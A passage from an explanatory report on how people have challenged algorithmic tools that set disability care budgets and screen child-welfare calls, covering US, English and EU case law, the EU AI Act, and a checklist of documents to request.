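Yet publishing the new table does not fix a weakness in how it was built. Consultants looked for the characteristics that best explained what the state spent on each person in 2016, so the table is trained to predict cost. By then the state had sharply reduced extra funding. If people went without care that year, the table may treat the reduced spending on them as normal.

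The state also kept each person's budget within 20% of their 2016 spending. The table would have given 35.2% of people an increase of more than 20% and only 6.8% a cut of more than 20%, so the limits restricted increases for about five times as many people as they protected from larger cuts. Low spending does not prove low need, as with Australia's unspent funds.

Johnston allowed the new system because its standards were clear and people could contest errors. In September 2018 he dismissed the plaintiffs' claims as moot, since the old tool was gone and there was nothing left to decide. Anyone who objected to the new system would have to bring another lawsuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*.

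### Arkansas: a tool adopted without proper notice

After Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion with an algorithm in 2016, a group of people with severe physical disabilities said it had cut their care hours by an average of 43%. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had also gone to federal court with Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, and their case came before Judge Marshall in 2016.

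The Verge reported in 2018 that questioning in court had revealed mistakes in the software. The supplier had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few. Nobody had intended these cuts, and the people affected could not have detected the cause from their letters.

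The plaintiffs won on a narrower point. In May 2018, state judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the algorithm, and barred its use until the department gave proper notice. An agency that loses on procedural grounds like these can correct the procedure and adopt the same system again. The department then readopted the formula under an emergency rule. Griffen held it in contempt for "willful defiance", but the state supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

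The plaintiffs could not return to a system based on nurses' discretion, either. A federal Medicaid official told the state that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In 2019 Arkansas moved to a different assessment, in which staff add up the time that each task should take. A challenger can check this total more easily than the way an algorithm groups people, although someone still has to decide how many minutes to allow for a task such as bathing.

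### When the objection is to the amount of care

Due process and public notice give people a fairer procedure, but they may still receive too little care. American challengers have mostly used disability law to contest the amount of care. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without good reason is discrimination. Lower courts have since let people challenge cuts that put them at serious risk of being institutionalized.

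This argument has to succeed for each plaintiff individually. Winmill refused to rule that every budget cut created such a risk, because the plaintiffs ranged from people who needed constant help to others who were fairly independent. The argument's legal basis is also less secure than it was. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that states do not have to provide the services that keep disabled people at home. *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump's DOJ Questions Legal Protections* (Armour, 2026) reports that the opinion has added momentum to lawsuits in which states are contesting the requirement. The opinion cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and it does not affect arguments about secret or unreliable formulas.

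### English law: the formula is only a starting figure

English judges have limited what a formula may decide. In *Savva* (2010), the Court of Appeal considered the budget that Kensington and Chelsea council had set for a woman in poor health, starting from an indicative sum produced by its resource allocation system. The judges accepted this starting point, provided that the council then checked whether the sum would meet her needs. They also said she was entitled to an explanation of the final figure, which could be as short as a list of services, the hours assumed for each and the hourly cost.

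The Supreme Court took the same approach in *KM v Cambridgeshire* (2012). KM was a 26-year-old man who had been born without eyes and had severe physical and learning disabilities. The council offered about £85,000 a year, while an independent social worker put the cost of his care at about £157,000. Lord Wilson wrote that a council must cost the necessary services in reasonable detail to judge whether the indicative sum is too high, too low or about right. KM still lost because the council had improved its poor initial explanation by the time of the hearing, and the judges saw no point in making it decide again.

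Suppose an English council's formula gives the 84-year-old widow £190 a week, but she needs 14 hours of help at £22 an hour, which comes to £308. Under these rulings the council has to explain the £118 shortfall. It might show that her daughter willingly provides some of the hours or that a cheaper service would meet her needs. If it can only repeat that her points came to £190, she has a strong case. Neither she nor the judge has to understand the formula to see the gap between her needs and her budget.

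The Care Act 2014 has since put much of this into statute by defining a personal budget as the cost to the council of meeting the needs it must meet. Judges still give councils considerable discretion to decide what meeting a need involves. In 2017 the Court of Appeal let Oxfordshire cut the budget of Luke Davey, who has cerebral palsy and is registered blind, from £1,651 a week to £950, a 42% reduction that equals the largest alleged in Idaho.

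### European rights against automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to face a decision with serious effects that relies solely on automated processing. Agencies could once easily answer that the computer only produced a score and a member of staff made the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice weakened that answer in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

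The same reasoning could apply to a care agency. A court could well treat the score as the decision if staff depart from the default in two cases out of 100, but the agency has a better defence if they depart from it in 40. Override records therefore matter in court as well as in an audit. Among other exceptions to the right, a government can permit an automated system by passing a law with suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which most care assessments contain.

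In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Under this rule, Idaho's "trade secrets" refusal would have gone to a regulator or court at the outset.

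These rights help a person who wants to understand one result. A care agency could tell the widow that a third fall would move her into a higher band without disclosing that officials had raised that band's threshold to save money. The rulings also do not bind British courts, and Britain relaxed its own restrictions on automated decisions in 2025.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the agency whether or not anyone complains. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Suppliers must test such a system, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. Before using the system, an agency must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The agency must also give trained staff the authority to oversee the system, keep its logs, tell the people affected,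 and register its use in an EU database with a summary of the rights assessment. Anyone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The Act will not cover many care formulas, because it does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. That probably excludes points questionnaires like those the English councils use, but the Act would probably cover a model that learned its weights from old cases.

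Child protection screening fits the Act's high-risk categories badly. A model that decides which families get an essential support service is probably covered, but a hotline score that decides whom to investigate does not grant or withdraw a benefit. Another category covers tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when they are used by or on behalf of law enforcement. On a plain reading, a tool like Allegheny's would escape the high-risk duties if a European child welfare agency used it to choose investigations. The same model would probably be high-risk if the agency used it to offer home visits, so the more intrusive use would carry fewer duties. The GDPR applies to both uses, and the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list.

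### Challenges outside court

Complaints, ombudsmen and journalists can challenge a rule at lower cost than a lawsuit. An ombudsman can examine thousands of cases together and see documents that the agency would not give a complainant, but usually cannot order a change. In Australia, for example, the department only "noted" the ombudsman's main recommendation on overrides. Press reports have no legal force, but they may lead an agency to decide that a tool is no longer worth defending.

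Oregon's decision to drop its screening algorithm in 2022 is the clearest example in child welfare. At the end of April that year, the Associated Press published an investigation of the Allegheny tool, on which Oregon had modelled its own. It included research suggesting that the tool, used alone, would have flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. A few weeks later, Oregon officials told hotline staff by email that the state would stop using its algorithm at the end of June. They said the change followed "extensive analysis" and would reduce disparities in who was investigated. A spokesman also said the algorithm would not work with the state's new screening process, so the press coverage may have been only part of the reason.

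Oregon moved to Structured Decision Making, the rule-based tool that Kentucky uses. Its screeners still had to decide which calls led to an investigation, with the same number of investigators. Withdrawing a model does not require anyone to say how many cases the old threshold missed or how many the new rules will miss. Campaigners who win a withdrawal should ask for those figures while officials are still answering questions.

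### What to ask for, and in what order

The first requests have short deadlines, and the later ones depend on what the earlier ones turn up.

1. Ask for existing help to continue during the challenge. Under West Virginia's new system, a person has 13 days after receiving a refusal to request a hearing and keep their previous services until it is over. Judges in all three American states granted plaintiffs some protection of this kind.
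2. Ask for the person's own answers, the calculation and the reason for any change since last year. This has succeeded widely. A court order in Idaho gives people copies of their budget calculations, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents*, and the settlement added the assessor's scoring book, the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports. *Savva* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* support similar requests in Europe.
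3. Ask for the rule itself, including the weights, the cut-offs, the staff manual and every earlier version. Comparing versions shows what changed when budgets fell. An Idaho order published by Justia required the state to provide unredacted spreadsheets and all the previous versions it held. West Virginia's algorithm stayed secret until the state gave it up.
4. Ask how the agency built and tested the tool: how many records it discarded, what error rate its staff expect and when they last checked. These questions won the Idaho case. They need an expert, and the state had to pay $400,234 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees for the first four years.
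5. Ask for the number of overrides each year, in each direction, with the instructions that staff received. The West Virginia figures came from an official's sworn statement, and they showed a change that the algorithm alone would not have revealed.
6. Ask for the spending forecast attached to each version of the formula or threshold, and the minutes of the meeting that chose between them. This is the request most likely to prove a hidden objective conflict. None of the American rulings described here mentions such a document, so a challenger should name it specifically and expect the agency to resist.
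7. Ask for a remedy that will outlast the case. It should include a date for each test of the new tool, a person with the power to change a wrong result, and a publisher's written consent to disclose the manual before the agency signs a contract. Idaho's plaintiffs won an order for regular testing in 2016, and almost ten years later the state was still choosing a tool to test.
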